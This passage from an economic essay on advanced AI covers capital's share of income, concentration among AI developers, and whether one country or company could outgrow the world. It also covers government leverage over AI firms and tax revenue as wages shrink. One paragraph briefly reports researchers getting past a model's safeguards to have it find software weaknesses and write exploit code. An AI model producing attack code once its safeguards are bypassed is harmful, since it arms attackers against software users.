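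Albrecht argues that capital can grow without limit only if its return always covers depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that savers want for delaying spending. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of AI hardware reduces the value of the last. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year and savers wanted 3%, machines would have to return 33% a year before depreciation, however many already existed. If the return ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, and capital's share of income might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

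Binder's calculation suggests that machines could clear this hurdle for some time. A doubling time of 1.2 years means growth of about 78% a year, after replacing equipment that wears out. But Binder counts goods, and investors care about their value. In Trammell's example, one robot could become 100 within a year, but the price of robots could fall so fast that the owner's wealth grew far less than a hundredfold. Land and energy would also run short eventually. Albrecht is therefore probably right that a capital share of exactly 100% is an extreme case, but even a share of 80% would leave workers with only a fifth of national income.

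Even near-complete automation might leave labour with most of the income. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses a task model like Jones and Tonetti's, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The automated share of tasks approaches 100% without reaching it, but in the simulation capital's share of income levels off at about one third. Machine-made goods become so cheap that they account for a limited part of spending, while workers earn high pay for the few essential tasks that remain.

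Two forces pull against each other in this model. If machines do a fraction β of tasks, capital income divided by labour income is

(β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (*K*/*L*)^ρ

If the elasticity is 0.5, machines do half the tasks and labour earns two thirds of income, then ten times as much capital per worker would raise labour's share to 95%. But if machines also came to do 90% of the tasks, the first factor would grow 81-fold and labour's share would drop to about 20%. Wages would still more than double, because output would rise more than sevenfold. Capital per worker would have to grow 81-fold to keep labour's share at two thirds.

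The result of Aghion and colleagues therefore depends on the pace of automation. They note that capital's share goes to 100% in the same model if machines take over tasks fast enough relative to investment. Their result also requires that some task always remains for people, which Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation rules out.

History fits the model reasonably well so far. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. The task figures are rough because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". In their simulations, capital's share rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything, falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need people, and stays near 37% in a case between the two. Past data cannot show which of these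 futures to expect, because they differ only in the last few tasks.

### Would people still pay for human work?

In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, January 2026), Ben Thompson argues that some work may remain because customers want a person to do it. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and 200 years later about 1% did. The others moved into work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined and that paid far better. Thompson expects people to value human art, performance and company more as robot-made goods become ordinary. He also finds it inconsistent to worry about inequality amid plenty, because if envy would survive in a world where machines met every material need, the desire for other people would survive too and would create jobs.

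Imas has some experimental evidence for this. He and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print, and told them that either a person or an AI had made it. When only one copy existed, people offered much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the AI print's value didn't change. The premium seems to come from a connection with a particular artist, which is hard to produce in bulk. Imas thinks it could extend to jobs such as medicine, where patients might pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis that a machine had made, but he stresses that nobody has the data to say how far.

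Trammell doubts that human services would take a large share of spending. He imagines that a Mongolian in the distant past who knew machines were coming might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors created new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

High saving by owners would also limit what workers could earn. Suppose owners reinvest 90% of their income in machines built by other machines and spend the other 10% on human services. Workers spend half of their wages on one another's services and half on machine-made goods. Total wages then equal a fifth of the owners' income, or about 17% of all income. Thompson's jobs would keep labour's share near its present level only if owners spent much more of their income or workers bought very few machine-made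 goods.

### Would owners keep their property?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks the premises describe a world that makes no sense. He lists several of their unstated assumptions: humans survive and thrive, they remain the main owners of capital, they make sensible decisions even though machines outthink them, and everyone respects private property at any scale.

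The assumption about human ownership is especially doubtful. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would earn the highest returns and eventually hold almost everything. If the law barred them from owning property, they would struggle to do business. Mowshowitz also sees a tension between relying on secure property rights and calling for heavy taxes on wealth. Thompson likewise finds it odd to imagine that AI with such extraordinary abilities would still be subject to human control and the property laws of 2025.

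The possibility that present property law will not last does not make concentration less likely. A legislature might redistribute the machines, but AI systems or a small armed group might also seize them. Trammell and Patel's forecast is best read as a description of what would happen if present property law continued to work.

Thompson and Mowshowitz also question whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. Thompson asks why people would need to own robots that met all their wants. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousandfold gain in wealth even if others owned galaxies, but points out that people with neither capital nor valuable labour would die without transfers, however cheap goods became. He is more concerned that great wealth could become political power.

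### Who owns capital now

In the US private business sector, capital's share of income was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. Labour's share fell from 67% to 58% between 2000 and 2023. AI can explain little of this fall, because the whole market for generative AI was worth only $3 billion in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra (2024) in *Concentrating Intelligence*.

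Economists also disagree about whether labour's share of income has fallen. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share is lower and steadier across the whole US economy than in business alone. Imas points to research that finds no fall in labour's share when accounting methods are held constant. He said in June 2026 that studies of US employment had found hardly any sign of an effect from AI, apart from weaker growth in jobs for junior software developers.

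Earlier computers did not earn their owners a growing share of the economy. Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so quickly that information technology has stayed below 5% of US value added since the 1980s. AI may be different. Patel observed in June that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out.

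Company shares are the part of household wealth most likely to gain from automation, and a small minority owns most of them. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

These numbers may understate how widely pension funds spread the income from capital. A nurse with no investments of her own may have a pension that depends on the profits of chip makers. If workers' pension funds owned most of the robots, retired people could have fairly equal incomes even with a capital share of 80%, though young people without savings would fare badly. But pension fund members have little say in how the machines companies own are used. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta and can decide to build data centres instead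 of paying dividends, even though the company's profits belong to all its shareholders.

Ownership can also affect whether automation makes households richer on average. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that own only part of the extra profit from automation. In one scenario, with narrow ownership, heavy losses for low-skilled workers and equipment that quickly becomes obsolete, automation reduces household consumption and the capital stock. In another, with broader ownership and larger productivity gains, it increases both. Bayraktar's rough comparison with US data puts the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. The scenarios differ in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of ownership.

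### Why so few companies make advanced AI

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but giving another customer access to it costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $10. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that such fixed costs create a strong tendency towards concentration. Developers also need scarce researchers and large amounts of data. *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, explains that they have reasons to merge with the companies that supply their chips or sell products built on their models.

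The supply of chips is even more concentrated. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the two researchers' work, describes Nvidia as a near-monopoly supplier of computing power for AI. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that the company earned net income of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. That profit margin of more than half is consistent with a near-monopoly.

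A market with few AI developers has not always been profitable. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. Users who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers barely covered their running costs. When products are this similar, companies undercut one another and customers receive most of the benefit.

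A company whose AI greatly accelerated its own research might open a lead that rivals could not close. Imas contrasts electricity, which mostly enriched the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. Whether AI turns out more like electricity or social media depends partly on free, downloadable models. If these stay six to nine months behind the best models, most businesses could soon use AI nearly as good, and anyone invested in a broad stock fund would share in the gains.

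Under strong competition, developers who fear losing their lead have less freedom to slow down for safety. Trammell suggests that a large lead need not create a few vast fortunes, since the leading company could be public and have millions of shareholders. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any work, the market for it would be the entire economy, and the companies that controlled it would gain political and social power as well as profit. Their concern would remain even if wide share ownership spread the profit, because whoever ran the company would still control the machines.

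## Whether one company or country could outgrow the rest

### From factories to weapons

Industrial output becomes military power when a government directs it to weapons. A steel mill that supplies builders and car makers in peacetime can supply steel for shells and tanks in wartime. Binder recounts that American military planners took up Leontief's input-output tables because they feared a war with the Soviet Union and wanted to know how fast industry could make that switch.

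An automated economy could switch to arms production more easily than today's economy, because the heavy industries that dominate it when it is growing fastest also supply arms factories. It also would not have to divide its people between factory work and fighting. Binder expects that a small country with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous one without it, and thinks many countries have the raw materials for an enormous industrial base.

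A head start is worth more when growth is fast. Suppose two economies of the same size grow at the same rate once they automate, but one starts earlier. When both are growing, the leader's output is larger than its rival's by a factor of

2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

If output doubles every year, a head start of two years is two doublings, so the leader produces four times as much.

| Doubling time | Leader's output after a two-year head start |
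|---|---|
| 30 years (roughly the recent pace) | 1.05 times its rival's |
| 2.2 years | 1.9 times |
| 1.2 years | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |

A leader with four times its rival's output could match everything the rival made by using a quarter of its own capacity. If the rival put 40% of its output into weapons, the leader could match that with 10% of its own.

More weapons do not guarantee victory. The United States far outproduced North Vietnam and still lost the war. A rival with a few hundred nuclear missiles could destroy the leading country's cities, however many drones the leading country had, unless that country could intercept the missiles or destroy them before launch. A much larger industrial base would help the leading country do either, so a nuclear-armed rival might be tempted to attack before the leading country's industry grew that large.

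### Why a larger economy could pull away

If two economies both kept doubling every year, a fourfold lead would stay fourfold. For one country to leave all the others behind, its growth rate would have to rise as it got bigger. Tom Davidson explored that possibility in a tentative essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argued that growth alone might give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm. Davidson set aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

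The argument uses a simple growth formula:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years, and *k* sets how strongly output speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson argues that growth would follow this pattern because robots would restore the old feedback between output and labour, and because a larger economy does more research.

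Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and grows at 6% a year, and another starts with 40 units and grows at 4%. At the start, each country's growth rate divided by its output, *k*, is 0.001.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

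If both countries had grown at the same constant rate, the shares would have stayed at 60% and 40%.

In the formula, the larger country's output becomes infinite two months after the last row. That is impossible, so growth must slow down at some point, and the larger country's final share depends on how fast growth gets before it slows. In the last row, output would double again within a month. Davidson finds it plausible that, with the best possible technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

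Binder's calculation does not support this part of the argument, because it gives a constant growth rate. The acceleration has to come from better technology, which is also what other countries can most easily copy.

### Trade and the threshold of one half

The formula treats each country as if it did not trade with the others. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the larger trading bloc, rather than the larger country, should outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while every country had AGI, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it with the remaining three quarters. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

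Davidson thinks the United States could reach that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US share to about 70%. This makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since the US share is already about a quarter and can't itself grow eightfold. The precedent is still weak, because Britain started from a very small share and never came close to producing half of the world's output.

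A bloc of countries is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) required a huge industrial build-out.

A leader above the threshold could continue to trade. Since it would outgrow the others even without trade, it could threaten to stop and accept only deals that kept it ahead.

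### Countries that cannot make everything

No country produces everything that a modern economy needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to reproduce decades of engineering if it lost access to them.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. In his example, an abrupt end to trade cuts output to a third everywhere, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would regain its old output in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

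The reply assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it while the rest of the world lost only one third, the leader's share would drop to 43%, less than the rest of the world combined. A country that relied on foreign chip-making machines might well lose more than its suppliers did. This objection is weaker against a bloc that includes those suppliers.

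### Copying

Copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt methods that already existed. Davidson gives two examples from AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a single published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

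A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and the companies would fight it. The task is even harder because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by directing them where they are. Davidson imagines AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might also keep most of the profit.

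Davidson considers copying the strongest of the objections but is unsure whether it succeeds. The objection is weaker if copying takes a fixed amount of time, because the same delay leaves a follower further behind when growth is fast. A follower one year behind has about 98% of the leader's output at 2% growth, but only half if output doubles every year and about 1/4,000 if it doubles every month. But followers with good AI of their own could also copy faster.

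Davidson can imagine a leader making the effort in two situations. In the first, a small group seizes control of a country and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, which lets it block any sale it dislikes. In the second, which he considers more likely, the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### Why a winning bloc might not break up

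If a bloc outgrew the rest, its members would have seen how a smaller group among them could outgrow the others. In Davidson's illustration, 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson answers that a bloc's members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might trust that no faction within it would find an equally strong cause to unite around. A single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from outgrowing the other half.

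The reply about ideology seems overstated. Allies with the same political system still compete over trade and technology, and a disagreement that matters little when the economy grows 2% a year could determine which ally dominates the other when it doubles every year.

### Resources in space

A country could also gain an advantage by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined.

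This would not necessarily increase a leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might capture only 60% of the new energy, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their part. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

Even dividing the solar system's energy in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it runs out of things to invent, the others catch up, and its share falls. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, the others could copy every machine it had and still have only a tenth of the energy to run them.

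The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory. A country strong enough to collect most of the Sun's energy might ignore the treaty, but then it could no longer say it had outgrown the rest without breaking international norms.

### How far ahead the leader is today

The US government has considered a milder version of the same question. In January 2026, the president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence, after 25 years in which many poorer countries have grown faster than the richest.

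The studies the council collects estimate that AI will raise GDP by between 1% and 45%, mostly over about ten years. Even if the United States alone received the largest of these gains, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%. The council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, but it cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output would grow by 45% a year if machines could do every human task. At that rate, output would double in just under two years, which is fairly close to Binder's figures.

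The council ranks the United States first on most current measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10–20% of the total.

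The lead in AI model quality is much smaller. The council quotes a Microsoft report which found that seven countries had models among the top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. If industrial output doubled every year and the same delay applied, the leader would produce about 1.9 times as much as a follower of equal size. AI use has spread even more widely. The United States accounts for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT.

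The Council of Economic Advisers describes an American strategy of global dominance through technology exports, but exports spread the technology, and Davidson's scenario requires the leader to withhold it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China while encouraging sales to friendly countries. This is more consistent with a bloc outgrowing its rivals than with one country outgrowing all the others.

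### One company against the world

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research first, and then protect it by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's high-quality cognitive labour.

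The company would still need factories, power stations and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company could not overtake everyone else just by buying capital, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that built more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth by the end, more than everyone else combined.

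The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. The table below keeps the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, so he thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world. It would have to keep its monopoly for eight to nine years, while the rest of the world's capital was also growing.

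He later became somewhat less sceptical. In a note added to the essay, he wrote that the relevant starting point was the much more capable AI that might exist after a "software intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their own software, rather than AGI itself. Such AI might design machines that copy themselves much faster.

Building enough to double every month would still be extraordinarily difficult. By the formula for delays given earlier, if new plants took three months to build, each one would have to produce its own value in new equipment about every five and a half days once it was running. The company would also depend on suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the gains or wait for a competitor to appear.

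One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can decide not to sell anything that would help others catch up, while a government would have to impose that decision on thousands of firms. The company's major disadvantage is that it operates on the territory of a state, which would notice a private firm acquiring enough industry to arm itself and would have strong reason to intervene.

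### The company that had an army

The East India Company is the best-known example of a business that armed itself. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The revenue helped pay for an army that went on to conquer much of India, which the company then governed.

In Britain, the East India Company remained a company that depended on Parliament. When it ran short of money in 1772, it asked for a loan, and Parliament attached conditions. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown.

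Britain ended the East India Company's rule in India in 1858, 93 years after the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Britain had time to act slowly because the company never came close to outproducing it. If a company's physical capital doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in the five years a government might take to agree on a response.

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) compares the owners of today's technology companies with the chartered companies of colonial times. Thomas Hobbes complained in the seventeenth century that powerful corporations were "like worms in the entrails of a natural man". Atal sees an important difference in that today's owners do not keep armies but rely on the state's power, which they try to capture through campaign donations and political allies. Atal puts their donations to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign at nearly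 $400 million.

In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed that technology companies with enough land and $1 billion to invest be allowed to levy taxes and run their own courts and school districts. The plan met immediate opposition and the governor dropped it. The power to tax would have come from a state, as the East India Company's charter did.

Taggart and Schindler, in the same collection, describe influence running in the other direction. As rivalry between the United States and China has grown, governments have drawn technology firms into national security work, and firms such as OpenAI and Palantir have sought defence contracts. A company could then become very powerful by working with a state, without having to defeat one.

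### What a government can do to a company

A company's home government starts with far more force than the company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is therefore less likely to rule the world than a government AI project. The government can monitor the company and, once it sees the danger, take control by force or threaten to.

A government's legal powers differ mainly in how quickly they work. A legislature can tax a company, require a licence for its models or limit how many data centres it may own, but new laws take time and the company can lobby against them. Antitrust law, which lets governments break up monopolies or block mergers, is slower still. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, but the company wasn't broken up until 1984. If a company's capital doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

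A government could seize an AI company quickly, but the law restricts this. President Truman took over the American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could authorise a seizure, though the US constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. The government would also need people who knew how to run the models, and many might refuse to stay.

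According to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed nationalisation and wrote that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Governments could also buy shares in AI companies, which would give them income and influence.

Without a new law or a seizure, a government can also stop buying a company's products or restrict whom the company sells to. The US government used both powers against Anthropic in 2026.

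### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Under the company's terms, the military could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass spying on Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

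Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the rest of the timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

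President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two places, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an AI model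 with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

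The Pentagon punished Anthropic severely but did not get what it had asked for, because the company kept its restrictions. As a buyer, the Pentagon can only refuse to buy, but its refusal has effects far beyond the military's own purchases because so many firms sell to it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

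The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic partly because other companies were ready to replace it. OpenAI signed a defence contract within days of the break and said the contract contained the same safeguards that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. A company with the monopoly that Davidson imagines would be much harder to blacklist. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude suggest that a military can quickly come to rely on a supplier. The judges' concern about AI that stops working would be far more serious if AI controlled most of the weapons.

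### The export control on Claude Fable 5

The government was able to act faster through export controls than through any other power. Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model.

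The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A rule about foreigners thus made a leading AI product unavailable worldwide, including in the United States, within three days of its release.

Anthropic maintained that the danger was small and said its tests showed that weaker models already on the market could find the same weaknesses. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

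Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the controls may not have prompted all of it. Even so, officials reached a working arrangement with the company in under three weeks, whereas the Pentagon's dispute has lasted most of the year.

Both episodes concern a company that depends on income from customers and obeys court orders and government directives. They are good evidence that a government can control an AI company today, but weaker evidence that it could control one that owned its own mines, power stations and robot factories, because such a company would lose much less if the government cut off its sales.

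If a government did take over the leading AI company, it would inherit the company's advantage with no stronger government above it. Forethought suggests that other countries would be the remaining check. They could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless the leader gave them access to its AI. Such threats would work best before the leader had built its own chip industry.

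## What happens to tax revenue when wages shrink

Suppose a British insurance company uses software to replace a claims handler who earns £50,000 a year. The government loses her income tax and the national insurance contributions (Britain's payroll tax) that she and her employer paid. The average tax on British wages is 46%, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), a report by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster. At that rate, the job brought in £23,000 a year in tax.

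If the whole £50,000 becomes profit, corporation tax and capital gains tax recover part of the loss. The OBR puts the average tax on profits at 27%, which would raise £13,500. The government would be £9,500 worse off, or 19p for every pound that moves from wages to profits. The true gap is probably smaller, because the 46% appears to include income tax on pensions and self-employment as well as on wages.

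Much of the saving may never become taxable British profit. If the insurer pays an American software company £20,000 a year, its extra profit is only £30,000, which yields £8,100 in tax. If competition forces it to pass the saving on through lower premiums, there is no extra profit to tax. In an article for the Windfall Trust, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues argue that gains passed on as lower prices escape tax altogether. This is slightly overstated, because customers will spend some of what they save on goods that carry VAT.

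VAT receipts also depend on who has the money. The claims handler probably spent most of her income, while wealthy shareholders save a larger share of theirs, so the government collects less VAT or collects it years later.

The effect on public finances depends mostly on what she does next. If she finds another job at the same salary, the government collects the £23,000 again and keeps the tax on the insurer's extra profit. If she doesn't, it may have to pay her benefits as well.

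### The most a wage tax can raise

A government could respond to shrinking wages by raising the tax rate on them, but beyond some point a higher rate brings in less money because people work less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate this limit with a standard production function:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^a × *L*^(1 − a)

*A* is productivity, and *Y*, *K* and *L* are again output, capital and labour. Under competition, the owners of capital earn a fraction *a* of output and workers earn the rest, 1 − *a*. How much people work depends on the fraction of their pay that they keep after a tax at rate *t*:

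*L* = *L*₀ × (1 − *t*)^e

Here *L*₀ is the amount of work people would do without the tax, and *e* is the elasticity of labour supply. If *e* is 0.5, a tax that cuts take-home pay by 10% reduces work by about 5%.

Total wages are a fixed fraction of output, so they shrink in proportion to (1 − *t*)^(e(1 − a)). They fall by less than hours do, because hourly pay rises as labour becomes scarcer. Revenue is the tax rate multiplied by total wages, so it is proportional to

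*t* × (1 − *t*)^(e(1 − a))

This is largest when *t* = 1/(1 + *e*(1 − *a*)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the maximum revenue as a share of output:

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

The table below uses an elasticity of 0.5. Its last column shows what wage taxes would raise at an average rate of 22%, roughly the present US rate if taxes on labour provide 55% of all tax revenue, as estimated earlier.

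| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, % of output | Revenue at a 22% rate, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 49% | 14% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% | 7% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 2% |

All US taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. If labour's share fell below about 29%, wage taxes alone could not raise that much, whatever the rate. A government would face problems well before wage tax revenue reached its maximum. In the model, a 75% tax on wages makes output more than a third smaller than with no wage tax.

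However, the limit is a share of output, and output might grow enormously. Suppose output rises from 100 units to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 65% to 10%. Total wages still rise, from 65 units to 100, and the maximum revenue nearly doubles, from 49 units to 95. At an unchanged tax rate, revenue would rise by 54%, in line with wages.

Whether twice the revenue would be enough depends on what the government needs to buy. If machines had made most goods much cheaper, the government could buy far more of them. But if it wanted to keep up with a rival's automated arms factories, it would have less than a tenth of its own economy's output to spend.

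In this simplified model, the tax is a flat rate that never changes, companies earn no monopoly profits, and taxes on consumption stay the same. The economists choose the value of capital's share, so the table compares different economies rather than tracing one economy as it automates.

The model also holds the capital stock constant, which makes the limit too high in the long run. If people worked less, the return on capital would fall and investors would invest less. If they cut investment until the return recovered, output would fall in proportion to hours worked. The maximum revenue from wage taxes at a labour share of 65% would then be 43% of output instead of 49%, and wage taxes could no longer match present US revenue once labour's share fell below 37.5%.

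A different labour supply elasticity would not change the conclusion much. Even if people worked just as hard at any tax rate, a government could not collect more than their total wages.

### Four scenarios for American debt

When wages shrink, tax revenue depends on how heavily the government taxes profits. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated how AI would affect US federal debt under current tax and spending laws. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and added faster growth in productivity, meaning the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

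| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 30 years compared with baseline | Resulting debt, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower | 136 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower | 126 |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About 49 points lower | 126 |
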